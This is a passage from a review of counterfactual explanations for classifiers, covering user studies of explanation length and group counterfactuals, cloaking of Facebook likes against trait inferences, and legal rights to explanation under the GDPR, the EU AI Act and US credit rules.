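Diverse sets of explanations are useful to the recipient but unsuitable for measuring how much one person's explanations normally vary. One method in the review, CADEX, excludes the features it has already used, so its explanations cannot overlap. Using such a set as the baseline would make the differences between people look small. SEDC's further explanations often extend the same partial set of features, which would make those differences look large. A fair comparison needs either all of a person's explanations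 or a random sample of them.

### What a full comparison would require

No published study seems to have listed all the valid explanations for each person in a sample of behavioural data and compared the overlap among one person's explanations with the overlap between different people's. The spending study's overlap figures use only one explanation per customer. The two loans come closest, but they are only two cases from a table with 12 columns.

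Computation is one obstacle, since the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, study a type of explanation that joins all the nearest cases with a different verdict into one statement. Suppose a model assigns class 1 if features 1 and 2 are both present or if feature 3 is present. For someone who has only feature 1, the statement is "if feature 2 or feature 3 had been present". A program must find every smallest set of changes and every combination of new values that works. This takes a lot of computation, and it may be impossible if a feature can take infinitely many values.

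Such a statement would still leave out longer explanations. For the two visitors, the statements would be "without *p*" for the first and "without *q*, *r*, *s* or *t*" for the second. The two statements share no page, because {*q*, *r*, *s*} is not one of the first visitor's nearest cases.

A simpler test is to remove every feature that both people have and see whether each verdict changes, which takes one run of the classifier per person for each pair. If a person's verdict changes, that person has at least one explanation made up entirely of shared features. If it does not, and removing features can never raise the score, every explanation for that person includes a feature the other person lacks. In a linear model where some features lower the score, the same conclusion follows if the verdict stays the same after removing only the shared features that raise it. Removing *q*, *r* and *s*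 leaves the first visitor with a score of 0.7 and the second with 0.3, so both verdicts change. The test identifies the pairs for which the choice of explanation could be hiding a similarity, but it does not guarantee that the two explanations share a feature.

Comparing all of each person's explanations would probably give different results for different kinds of data. Many pairs of Facebook users share few or no liked pages, so their explanations could hardly overlap. In the spending study, many pairs of customers are above or below the median on the same features, so they may share explanations that the search never returned.

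## Experiments with people: short explanations and shared explanations

When a person has several valid explanations, the designer of the search decides whether that person gets a short one, a realistic one or one that also applies to other people. Experiments can test which kind helps. Most measure how well participants predict or control the system, how much they like the explanations, or both. The two kinds of result often differ.

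### Learning from the smallest change

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), people played an online game in which they fed imaginary aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model calculated how much the pack of aliens grew or shrank. The players did not know how their choices affected growth. Growth depended on the amount of plant 2, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. The other two plants had no effect.

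After every second round, players saw which choices would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactual, the smallest change to their choice that would have improved the result. The other group saw a "plausible" counterfactual, which had to be a case from the model's training data, so it tended to be further from the player's choice. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more.

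Instead, the players who saw the closest counterfactuals had clearly larger packs by the last round, with an effect size *d* of 1.10 (*d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation). In round 11, *d* was 0.69, but the *p*-value printed for that round does not seem to be corrected for comparing the groups in 12 separate rounds. Averaged over the whole game, the difference was not significant. Kuhl and colleagues excluded 26 of the 100 players, 10 from the closest group and 16 from the plausible group, mostly for careless answers. These exclusions may have made the remaining groups less comparable.

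The more successful players were no better at identifying which plants mattered. On average, they judged 2.85 of the five plants correctly, compared with 3.21 in the other group and 2.5 for guessing, and the difference between the groups was not significant. They also did not find the explanations more helpful (the average ratings were 3.70 and 3.64), so a survey alone would have missed the advantage of the closest counterfactuals.

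This result favours small changes, but a small change can involve several features. A closest counterfactual can change three plants by one leaf each, while a more distant one can change a single plant by five leaves.

### Predicting verdicts and liking explanations

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested explanations from a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. The app used five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach. In the training phase, 127 participants predicted the app's verdict on 40 people and saw the correct answer after each prediction. One group also got a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. A second group got a causal explanation ("because he drank 5 units"), and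 a third got only the verdict. All three groups then predicted 40 more verdicts without feedback.

| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People given counterfactual explanations got about two more predictions right out of 40 than people given no explanation. The paper reports *d* = 0.22 for this difference, but its averages and standard deviations imply almost 0.6. The counterfactual group was not significantly more accurate than the causal group, but it was much more satisfied (*d* = 0.76) and trusting (*d* = 0.88).

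In four experiments with 731 people, Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How People Reason with Counterfactual and Causal Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Decisions*, also found that participants judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but did not predict the system's decisions any better with them. A doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), covers the driving experiment and two others, with 136 and 211 people, and concludes that counterfactuals have a small advantage in understanding as well.

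An explanation that people like but don't learn from can be harmful. Warren, Keane and Byrne cite an experiment with simulated insulin advice in which people who saw rule-based explanations felt that they understood the system better. But they predicted its decisions no better than people who saw no explanations, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

The type of feature made a larger difference than the type of explanation. In the second phase of the driving experiment, participants were much more accurate when they had to consider gender than when they had to consider weight (*d* = 0.96). Their accuracy improved between the phases for gender and stomach fullness, but not for the three quantities. This happened in all three groups, so the explanations did not cause it. Warren, Keane and Byrne suggest that the number of possible values may matter more than whether a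 feature is a category or a quantity, since gender had two values in their materials and drinking time had 60. If so, "had you not liked this page" should be easier to learn from than "had you spent a smaller share of your money on this", but participants in these experiments saw neither kind of explanation.

### How many changes people prefer

Each explanation in the driving experiment changed one feature, so the experiment did not test the effect of length. Studies of preferences give some evidence about it. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 people to imagine 20 loan refusals and choose between two sets of changes that would have reversed each one. The participants chose the set with fewer changes (the sparser one) about 69 percent of the time. Random choices would have given 50 percent, so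 this is a moderate preference for short explanations.

How hard the changes seemed mattered more. For 41 other people, Choudhury and colleagues estimated a personal weight *w*ₖ for the difficulty of changing each feature *k*, based on 25 earlier choices. They then calculated the cost of each option as

Σ *w*ₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / rangeₖ

Suppose incomes vary over a range of $100,000 and loan amounts over $50,000. An applicant could earn $5,000 more, which is 0.05 of the range, or borrow $5,000 less, which is 0.10. Without weights, the change in income is smaller. If the applicant finds income three times as hard to change as the loan amount, its weighted size is 0.15, and borrowing less becomes the smaller change. Both options change one feature, so they would tie if we only counted the features changed.

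Participants chose the option with the lower personal cost over the one with the smaller unweighted distance 80.2 percent of the time. They also had limits on the changes they would accept. One person ruled out any credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the numbers made no difference to participants' choices.

These people were choosing what they would be willing to do rather than what best explains a verdict. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 196 people, after excluding ten others. Satisfaction depended most on whether raters thought the changes were feasible and would work. Complexity seemed almost unrelated to the other qualities.

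However, the complexity scale ran from −2 for "too simple" to +2 for "too complex", with 0 as the ideal. If people dislike both extremes, the two effects can cancel out in a correlation. This seems to have happened, because satisfied raters mostly gave complexity scores near 0, while dissatisfied raters more often chose the extremes. People therefore seem to care about complexity, though one cannot tell from a rating of "too complex" how many features changed.

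Other evidence also suggests that the shortest explanation is not always the favourite:

- Warren, Keane and Byrne cite a study in which people appeared to prefer three or four changes.
- Domnich and colleagues cite research in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes, and doctors preferred those with the most causes.
- Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to produce their own counterfactuals for images. They made larger, meaningful edits instead of the smallest ones possible.

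By contrast, in the doctoral thesis's experiments with 213 and 313 people, participants generally preferred simple explanations. Their preference depended on how probable the explanation was and whether it concerned causes or effects.

No experiment from 2024 to 2026 seems to have varied only the number of changed features and then tested how well people could predict the system. The nearest result that Warren, Keane and Byrne describe is that when researchers made a system's rules more complex, people took longer and found the task harder, but their accuracy hardly changed. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, a method that builds counterfactuals from users' feedback improved both task performance and satisfaction among 70 participants. That experiment compared whole methods, so the benefit may not have come from the length of the explanations.

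SEDC's explanations on large behavioural data sets have a median of three features, which is close to what some people say they prefer. It is unknown whether they learn more about the model from three features than from one or ten.

### One explanation for several people

The experiments above treat each explanation separately, but dairy farmers in focus groups wanted explanations that covered several cows. They had tried a system that predicts which cows will fall ill, and it often flagged several similar cows at once. Separate explanations might give a healthy cell count of 19 for one cow and 74 for another. The farmers thought that a single target for all of them, such as 54, would reveal more about illness in the herd.

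Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, developed an algorithm for such group counterfactuals, which apply one change to many cases. It works as follows:

1. Take one person and the four most similar people with the same verdict.
2. Compute an ordinary counterfactual for each of the five, and note which features change most often.
3. Take values for those features from real people with the other verdict.
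4. Put each combination of values into all five records, and keep the one that changes the most verdicts.

Coverage is the share of the group whose verdict changes. In an example from the paper, a model predicts that three people earn less than $50,000 a year.

| Person | Actual weekly hours | Hours in own counterfactual | Hours in group counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| Mary | 40 | 62 | 50 |
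| Joe | 22 | 45 | 50 |

The shared explanation requires five more hours from Joe than his own does. Mary's required change is smaller under the shared explanation, so her own counterfactual was not the nearest one. All three people's individual explanations already contained the same feature (a Jaccard index of 1), and the group counterfactual only made its new value the same for everyone.

Likes and visits have no such values to adjust, so a shared explanation has to remove the same pages for everyone. The two visitors from the earlier example face a decision threshold of 1.0. The first visited *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* and scores 1.6, and the second visited *q*, *r*, *s* and *t* and scores 1.2. A third person visited only *v* and scores 1.0.

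| Pages removed | First person's score | Second person's score | Third person's score | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| *q* | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| *p*, *q* | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2 of 3 |
| *q*, *r*, *s* | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2 of 3 |
| *p*, *q*, *v* | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

Each person has an explanation with one page, but a shared explanation needs two pages to cover two people and three to cover all three. The shared explanation is also no longer irreducible, because *p* alone is enough for the first person and the second person never visited *p*.

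The smallest number of features needed to cover, say, 90 percent of a class would be a useful measure of what its members have in common. Unlike the average Jaccard index, it does not depend on which valid explanation the search returned for each person. However, it is hard to compute exactly. If everyone is so close to the threshold that removing any one page they visited changes their classification, covering the whole class means finding the smallest set of pages that includes at least one page visited by each person, which is NP-hard.

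Artelt and Gregoriades (2024) proposed another algorithm for finding one counterfactual that works for many cases, using customer satisfaction as their example. Global rules, like those from the spending study, also cover many people at once, but they describe who is in the class rather than what would take them out of it, as a group counterfactual does. Merging features into metafeatures could make a shared explanation shorter but less detailed.

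### Whether shared explanations help

Warren, Delaney and colleagues (2024) tested group counterfactuals with users in *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually*. The figures here come from the 2023 version of the work. The 207 participants predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000. In training, they saw 40 people, in eight sets of five similar ones, and received an explanation after each prediction. They then made the same kind of prediction about 40 other people without help.

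One group of participants saw a separate counterfactual for each person, a second saw group counterfactuals, and a third saw group counterfactuals with a hint that the person belonged to a set of similar people. Every explanation changed exactly two features, and the total size of the changes was about the same for separate and group counterfactuals.

| Explanations | Participants | Correct predictions afterwards | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
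|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 68 | 81.6% | 26.6 | 24.3 |
| Group | 70 | 83.9% | 25.8 | 24.8 |
| Group with hint | 69 | 83.2% | 28.5 | 25.9 |

The main tests found no significant difference between the three groups in accuracy, confidence, satisfaction or trust. The largest difference in accuracy was about one answer in 40, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

Warren and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvements as "modest but definite", because a separate test found a significant upward trend from separate explanations to group explanations, and then to group explanations with a hint. This is weak evidence that accuracy improved, because average accuracy did not follow that order. It was slightly lower for participants given group explanations with the hint than for those given them without it. The trend test also appears to treat the 40 questions, not the participants,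 as its sample.

About 80 percent of participants' answers were already correct during training, which left little room for improvement. The order of the cases may also have mattered. Accuracy tended to be higher for sets whose five members appeared close together. The correlation between the gaps and accuracy was strongest with the hint (−0.69) and weaker among participants with separate explanations. With only eight sets, even the stronger correlation is not significant by the usual standard.

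### Maps, populations and fairness

Three methods from 2026 also look beyond the individual case, though they have different aims.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, speed up the search for nearest counterfactuals in random forests and similar models. These models divide all possible records into boxes, and every record in a box gets the same verdict. The method works out the boxes once and stores them in an index. For each new person, it finds the nearest box with the desired verdict and moves the person's record to the closest point in that box. The result is always the nearest counterfactual, and each search takes between a few milliseconds and a fraction of a second.

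Preparation is the slow part, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the trees' depth. Khouna and colleagues tested the method on data sets with 7 to 23 features, far fewer than behavioural data have.

A map shows which people have the same nearest box, but these people can have different explanations. Suppose the nearest box for two applicants requires an income of at least $40,000 and debts of at most $10,000. The first applicant, with an income of $38,000 and debts of $5,000, has to earn more, while the second, with an income of $45,000 and debts of $12,000, has to owe less. Their explanations have no feature in common.

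Distributional counterfactuals concern a whole population. They answer questions such as how a bank's applicants would have had to differ for their risk scores to follow a given pattern. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVER*, search for an altered population that minimises

(1 − η)*Q*ₓ + η*Q*_y

*Q*ₓ measures how far the altered records are from the originals, *Q*_y measures how far the scores are from the target pattern, and η sets the balance between them. For example, four applicants might have risk scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, with a target of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Pairing the scores in order gives squared gaps of 0, 0, 0.16 and 0.16, so the last two applicants account for the whole difference. The method alters only the records that contribute most, tries several versions and keeps the best. It works for models without smooth scores, which the earlier gradient-based method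 could not handle. The result may leave many people's records unchanged, so it does not give each person an explanation.

Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, deal most directly with differences between people's explanations. Individual fairness, as they define it, requires that similar people get similar counterfactuals. Group fairness requires that groups such as men and women have equally effective changes available and an equal choice of them. Their method uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, to search for counterfactuals that meet either or both requirements. They report that it found such counterfactuals on three benchmark data sets while keeping the changes small and realistic.

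Ezzeddine and colleagues give the example of two refused loan applicants with comparable finances. One is told that he needs to earn 10,000 more, the other that she needs a co-signer and a better credit score. The researchers treat this difference as a sign of bias. It could be, but both explanations may be valid for both applicants, in which case the search simply returned different ones. Giving both applicants the same explanation would then remove an arbitrary difference without changing the model. It would also raise the measured overlap, so the overlap would no longer be evidence of how similar the applicants were.

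### Invented cases and people's own records

The game, driving app and loan experiments each used five features, few enough that a participant can keep them all in mind and notice what an explanation leaves out. The average Facebook user has 170 likes, which is probably too many for this, so the results may not apply to explanations based on likes.

The participants also judged invented cases, strangers' census records or loan applications that they only imagined making. In the alien game they got feedback on their own choices, but they made those choices for the game. People reading about their own likes or purchases know things that are not in the model's data, such as that a purchase was a gift. This could make a short explanation easier to dispute, or make it less convincing even when it describes the model correctly.

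None of these experiments tested how people react when they learn that others in their class got different reasons, and there may be no published test of this. The closest is the census experiment, in which one group of participants saw separate counterfactuals for similar people. The explanations were not about the participants themselves, and the researchers measured their accuracy, confidence, satisfaction and trust but did not ask whether the differences seemed unfair.

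## Uses in privacy, advertising and the law

Someone who learns which likes led to an inference can try to prevent it by cloaking, which means hiding those likes from the model. The model then computes the score as if the person had never liked the pages. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, measured how many likes people would have to hide, using data from 164,883 American Facebook users who had agreed to share their likes and survey answers. Their models made 23 inferences, on subjects such as sexual orientation, religion, politics, drug use, intelligence and personality.

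For each inference, the class was the 10 percent of users with the highest scores. A program hid each of these users' likes one at a time, starting with the like that raised the score most, until the user left the class. The main model was a logistic regression on 100 summary variables, each a weighted sum of likes. This model is still linear in the likes, so the procedure finds the smallest set of likes that must be hidden to move the user out of the class, as SEDC does.

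On average, users had to hide 7.5 likes, or about 2 to 4 percent of their total. The number varied a lot from person to person. Chen and colleagues plot two users whom the model rated as likely to be gay. Hiding fewer than ten likes sharply lowered one user's probability but hardly changed the other's.

| Inference | Likes to hide, everyone in the class | Correct inferences | Incorrect inferences | Everyone, naive Bayes model |
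|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbian | 3.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 15.5 |
| Gay man | 5.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 17.8 |
| IQ of 130 or more | 6.6 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 21.9 |
| Democrat | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 65.4 |
| Highly neurotic | 9.1 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 125.2 |
| Female | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 320.7 |
| Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 2.9 | 31.1 |
| Single | 13.7 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 101.7 |
| Mean of all 23 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 50.6 |

### Correct and incorrect inferences

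For 20 of the 23 inferences, people who had the trait needed to hide more likes than people the model had misclassified, so cloaking is harder for those who want to keep a real trait private. Chen and colleagues expected this difference, because a real trait tends to show in many of a person's likes, while a mistake may depend on a few accidental ones. The difference was largest for religion. Muslims had to hide about 28 likes to avoid the inference, while people wrongly classified as Muslim had to hide three.

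High neuroticism was one of the exceptions, but judging by the averages, only about 1 percent of the people in that class were highly neurotic, so the figure for correct inferences there covers few people.

### How the choice of model affects cloaking

The last column of the table comes from a naive Bayes model, which treats likes as independent evidence. It starts from the odds that a randomly chosen person has the trait and multiplies them by one factor for each like. Suppose a band has ten Facebook pages, its fans like all of them, and fans are twice as common among people with the trait as among people without it. Liking the ten pages should then double the odds, but naive Bayes doubles them ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024. If someone hides one of the pages, the other nine still multiply the odds by 512.

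Logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it can divide the evidence among the ten pages instead of counting it ten times. With naive Bayes, the average number of likes to hide rose from 7.5 to 50.6. For the inference "female", the average was 321, although users in that data had an average of 209 likes. Nobody can hide more likes than they have, so this model must have given its highest scores to people with unusually long records.

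Naive Bayes was slightly less accurate, but a company willing to accept that could use it to make cloaking much harder without taking any option away from its users.

### How long cloaking lasts

Hiding a set of likes does not affect the likes a person adds later. Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, using data from 220,489 Facebook users. They trained models to identify men, women, gay men, lesbians, Democrats and Republicans, and assigned people with roughly the top 5 percent of scores to each class. Explanations contained between two and eight likes on average, depending on the class.

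The data had no dates, so Goethals and colleagues simulated the passage of time. They removed a random half of each person's likes, trained the models on the rest, and hid the likes named in each explanation. Then they gradually put the missing half back. They counted only people who, without cloaking, would have been in the class at both the start and the end.

One example is a user called John, whom the model classified as a Republican. The explanation for this classification consisted of "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A", a fast-food chain.

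| | Likes | Score without cloaking | Score with two likes hidden | Score with related likes hidden too | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 88 | 0.161 | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.148 |
| After new likes | 175 | 0.260 | 0.225 | 0.126 | 0.194 |

Hiding the two likes initially brought John's score just below the threshold. He later liked additional conservative pages, and his score rose above the threshold again, even though the threshold had also risen. An irreducible explanation usually leaves the person close to the threshold, where a little new evidence can reverse the result.

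Most people returned to their original class as their records grew. Among users classified as male, 57.6 percent were still outside the class after their records had grown by 10 percent, and only 21.5 percent after they had doubled. More than 80 percent of the people classified as Republican returned to that class.

Goethals and colleagues therefore tried hiding metafeatures, which were 50 groups of pages produced by non-negative matrix factorisation. If an explanation contained a page from a group, they hid all the person's likes in that group, including future ones. John's two pages belonged to groups about right-wing politics and Christianity. With both groups hidden, he stayed out of the Republican class. This method still protected 86.6 percent of people from the inference "male" after their records had doubled.

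Two alternatives worked less well. Hiding likes by Facebook's own page categories, such as "Public Figure", removed more likes from view but gave less protection. Hiding enough individual likes to push the score well below the threshold helped at first, but protection again declined quickly because new likes remained visible.

The simulation assumes people's tastes stay the same, because the "new" likes are a random half of the old ones. Real tastes change, and a company may retrain its model, so the true rate of decline could be higher or lower.

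### What cloaking costs

The hidden likes can no longer be used for recommendations the person might want. Hiding individual likes left John with 173 of his 175, while hiding the groups left him with 149. To estimate the effect of this loss, Goethals and colleagues tested how well other models could still predict people's Big Five personality traits after cloaking. The predictions became less accurate, especially after people had hidden whole groups of likes or likes related to gender. The drops in accuracy were small in most cases, but the study could not show how much they would matter to a user or a company.

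Cloaking also needs the platform's cooperation. Users can remove a like themselves, but they create a record of songs played or pages visited just by using the service. Without a cloaking option, they would have to change what they listen to or read.

### What advertising notices disclose

In 2014, Facebook introduced a "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice, which Chen and colleagues (2016) describe as only partly transparent. Users could block certain advertisers and kinds of advertisement, and stop Facebook from using certain categories of information about them. Chen and colleagues wanted the notice to also show which data had led to the advertisement and let users hide just those data.

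Ramon and colleagues later suggested using counterfactual explanations in Facebook's notice and in AdChoices, an advertising industry programme. A notice could then read, "You would not have seen this advertisement if you had not liked these three pages." This would be more specific than a broad interest category. But if the notice listed only one page, the user in the earlier example, who had five one-page explanations, would not learn about the other four.

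Removing sensitive categories does not solve the problem either. Facebook announced in 2021 that advertisers could no longer select people by interests related to health, race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. Goethals and colleagues cite a report by the news organisation The Markup, which found that "Hispanic Culture" had disappeared from the options but "Spanish Language" remained. A model can also infer a trait when a person has liked no page that obviously reveals it. In an earlier study they cite, fewer than 5 percent of the users whom a model classified as gay had liked an explicitly gay page.

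### Whether individual explanations prevent gaming

Companies worry that people who know how a model works will adjust their records just to get a better result. Ramon and colleagues argue that individual explanations greatly reduce this risk because they apply to one person and may be of little use to others. They did not test this argument, and low overlap between explanations does not prove it. For example, John's explanation shows that liking Chick-fil-A raises the Republican score. In a linear model, hiding that like lowers the score by the same amount for everyone who has it, including people whose own explanations would be different.

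People can also pool their explanations, and the pool is more informative when the explanations overlap less. If a hundred people each contribute an explanation of three pages, the pool contains 300 pages if none overlap but only three if all are identical. How much this helps a newcomer depends on how sparse the data are. If 0.3 percent of users like each page, a newcomer will have liked only about one of the 300. The pool would need about 3,000 pages to include nine of the newcomer's likes. The spending data have only 285 categories, so a much smaller pool would be useful.

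Explanations also reveal something about the size of the weights. Suppose a linear model gives someone a score *e* above the threshold, and the explanation is {*q*, *r*, *s*}. Because removing all three pages changes the verdict and removing only two does not, the weights must satisfy

*w*_q + *w*ᵣ + *w*ₛ > *e*, and the sum of any two ≤ *e*

Each further explanation adds conditions of this kind, which narrow the possible weights. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that giving people many different explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, could reveal enough to reconstruct the model. They expect companies to resist both for this reason.

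Ramon and colleagues mention hiring and lending as areas where companies fear gaming. But loan data often have few columns, and nearly every applicant has a value in each, so one applicant's explanation is likely to be useful to others. The argument that one person's explanation is of little use to others is more convincing for page likes, where the stakes are usually lower. Even there, the person who receives an accurate explanation always learns what to change.

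### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in recital 71, and recitals help to interpret a law but are not binding. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues took this to mean a general overview of the system, which a company could put in a privacy notice.

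They recommended that companies go beyond what the law requires and give counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even when a human was partly involved. They added that such explanations need not disclose anyone else's data.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the law differently in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the information she received, her credit standing was very good.

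The Court held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, clearly enough for the person to contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The ruling contradicts Wachter and colleagues' view that the GDPR offered no such right, but it supports their emphasis on explanations that ordinary people can use.

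The judgment also comes close to recommending counterfactuals. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could" be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The word "could" makes this one possible way to comply, not a duty. The wording also leaves open how many variations a company should describe. One counterfactual describes a single change that would have helped CK, but "how far" may call for information about several changes or a range of values.

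The right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a contract can qualify, but a personality score that a company uses only to choose an advertisement may not. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't set a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

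### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* found no general duty to explain individual decisions in the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. The final law includes one in Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

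Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies to most systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which cover fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The article does not mention counterfactuals, and "main elements" could mean the most important factors rather than the smallest set of changes.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. But *Digital Omnibus AI* (SRD Rechtsanwälte, 2026) points out that the general date has not changed and that the amendment postpones only certain obligations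 and types of system. Article 86 will apply from December 2027 if the postponement covers every rule about Annex III systems, but it has applied since August 2026 if the postponement covers only the technical and organisational requirements for those systems.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Barocas and colleagues describe the rules as they stood in 2019. The lender must send the applicant a notice with the specific reasons, such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Lenders usually give no more than four. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must disclose the actual reasons and may not leave out any principal reason.

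The regulation does not define "principal reason". The official commentary suggests two ways to find one. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 100 points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
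|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| Payment history | 50 | 42 | 45 |
| Total | 90 | 102 | 123 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 15 points for time in the current job when compared with people who just passed, but 20 points for income when compared with all applicants. The main reason given to the applicant could therefore depend on the method, although a lender that listed both factors would avoid the problem.

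Neither method checks whether changing a factor would have changed the decision. If the reference group is people who just passed, raising the applicant's income score to the group's average gives a total of 95, which is too low to pass, so income alone is not a counterfactual explanation. Doing the same for time in the current job gives 105, which is enough to pass, so that factor alone is one. If the reference group is all applicants, raising either score to the average is enough to pass.

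Principal reasons also differ from counterfactuals in purpose. They are meant to show what counted against the applicant, including things nobody can change. A counterfactual search that prefers easy changes may leave those things out. Barocas and colleagues warn that this could hide the influence of a characteristic such as race and lead people to believe they controlled the result.

### When a suggested change is not feasible

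A counterfactual changes some features and keeps the rest fixed, but people's actions often change several at once. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with income and time in a job. Suppose a lender gives one point for every $1,000 of income and four points for every year in the current job, and requires 60 points. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job for three years gets 52. The explanation is that she would have got the loan with an income of $48,000.

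| What she does | Income points | Job points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Takes a new job at $48,000 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Waits a year and gets a $4,000 raise | 44 | 16 | 60 |

Suppose a loan applicant is told that she needs a higher income, so she moves to a better-paid job. She has followed the advice exactly, but she is now further from getting the loan because her time in the job has started again from zero. If she had waited in her old job, half the suggested raise would have been enough. She has no way of knowing this if the explanation does not mention time in the job.

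How hard a change is to make also differs between people, so Choudhury and colleagues estimated it separately for each participant. To tailor its advice to people's lives, a lender would have to collect more private information about them. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the explanation is supposed to give people more control.

Advice that was correct when given can stop working when the lender retrains its model. Wachter and colleagues suggest treating the explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the suggested change gets the loan under the old rules. Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also want lawmakers to consider requiring explanations that serve the applicant's best interests.

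This criticism applies much more to advice than to cloaking. Hiding a like from a model doesn't change the user's other likes, and the only effort is finding the setting.

### Whether similar people must get similar reasons

None of these provisions requires two people with similar records and the same result to receive similar explanations. The American rule against leaving out a principal reason comes closest, since two applicants refused for the same principal reason must both be told about it. But lenders can choose how to identify principal reasons, so two lenders could describe the same application differently and both comply.

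The GDPR, as the EU Court of Justice reads it, requires a company to explain the procedure it actually applied. If the same model assessed two people, their explanations should describe the same procedure. The examples of data that would have changed the result could still differ completely, since each person may have several valid counterfactuals and the company chooses which to give. Article 86 of the EU AI Act allows similar discretion, because it does not specify how to select the main elements of a decision.

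A person would also find it hard to discover that someone similar had received different reasons. In CK's case, an expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could have used the list to check the firm's account. Under the Court's ruling, a company that objects that such a list contains other people's protected data gives the list to the authority or court first, and the applicant may never see it.
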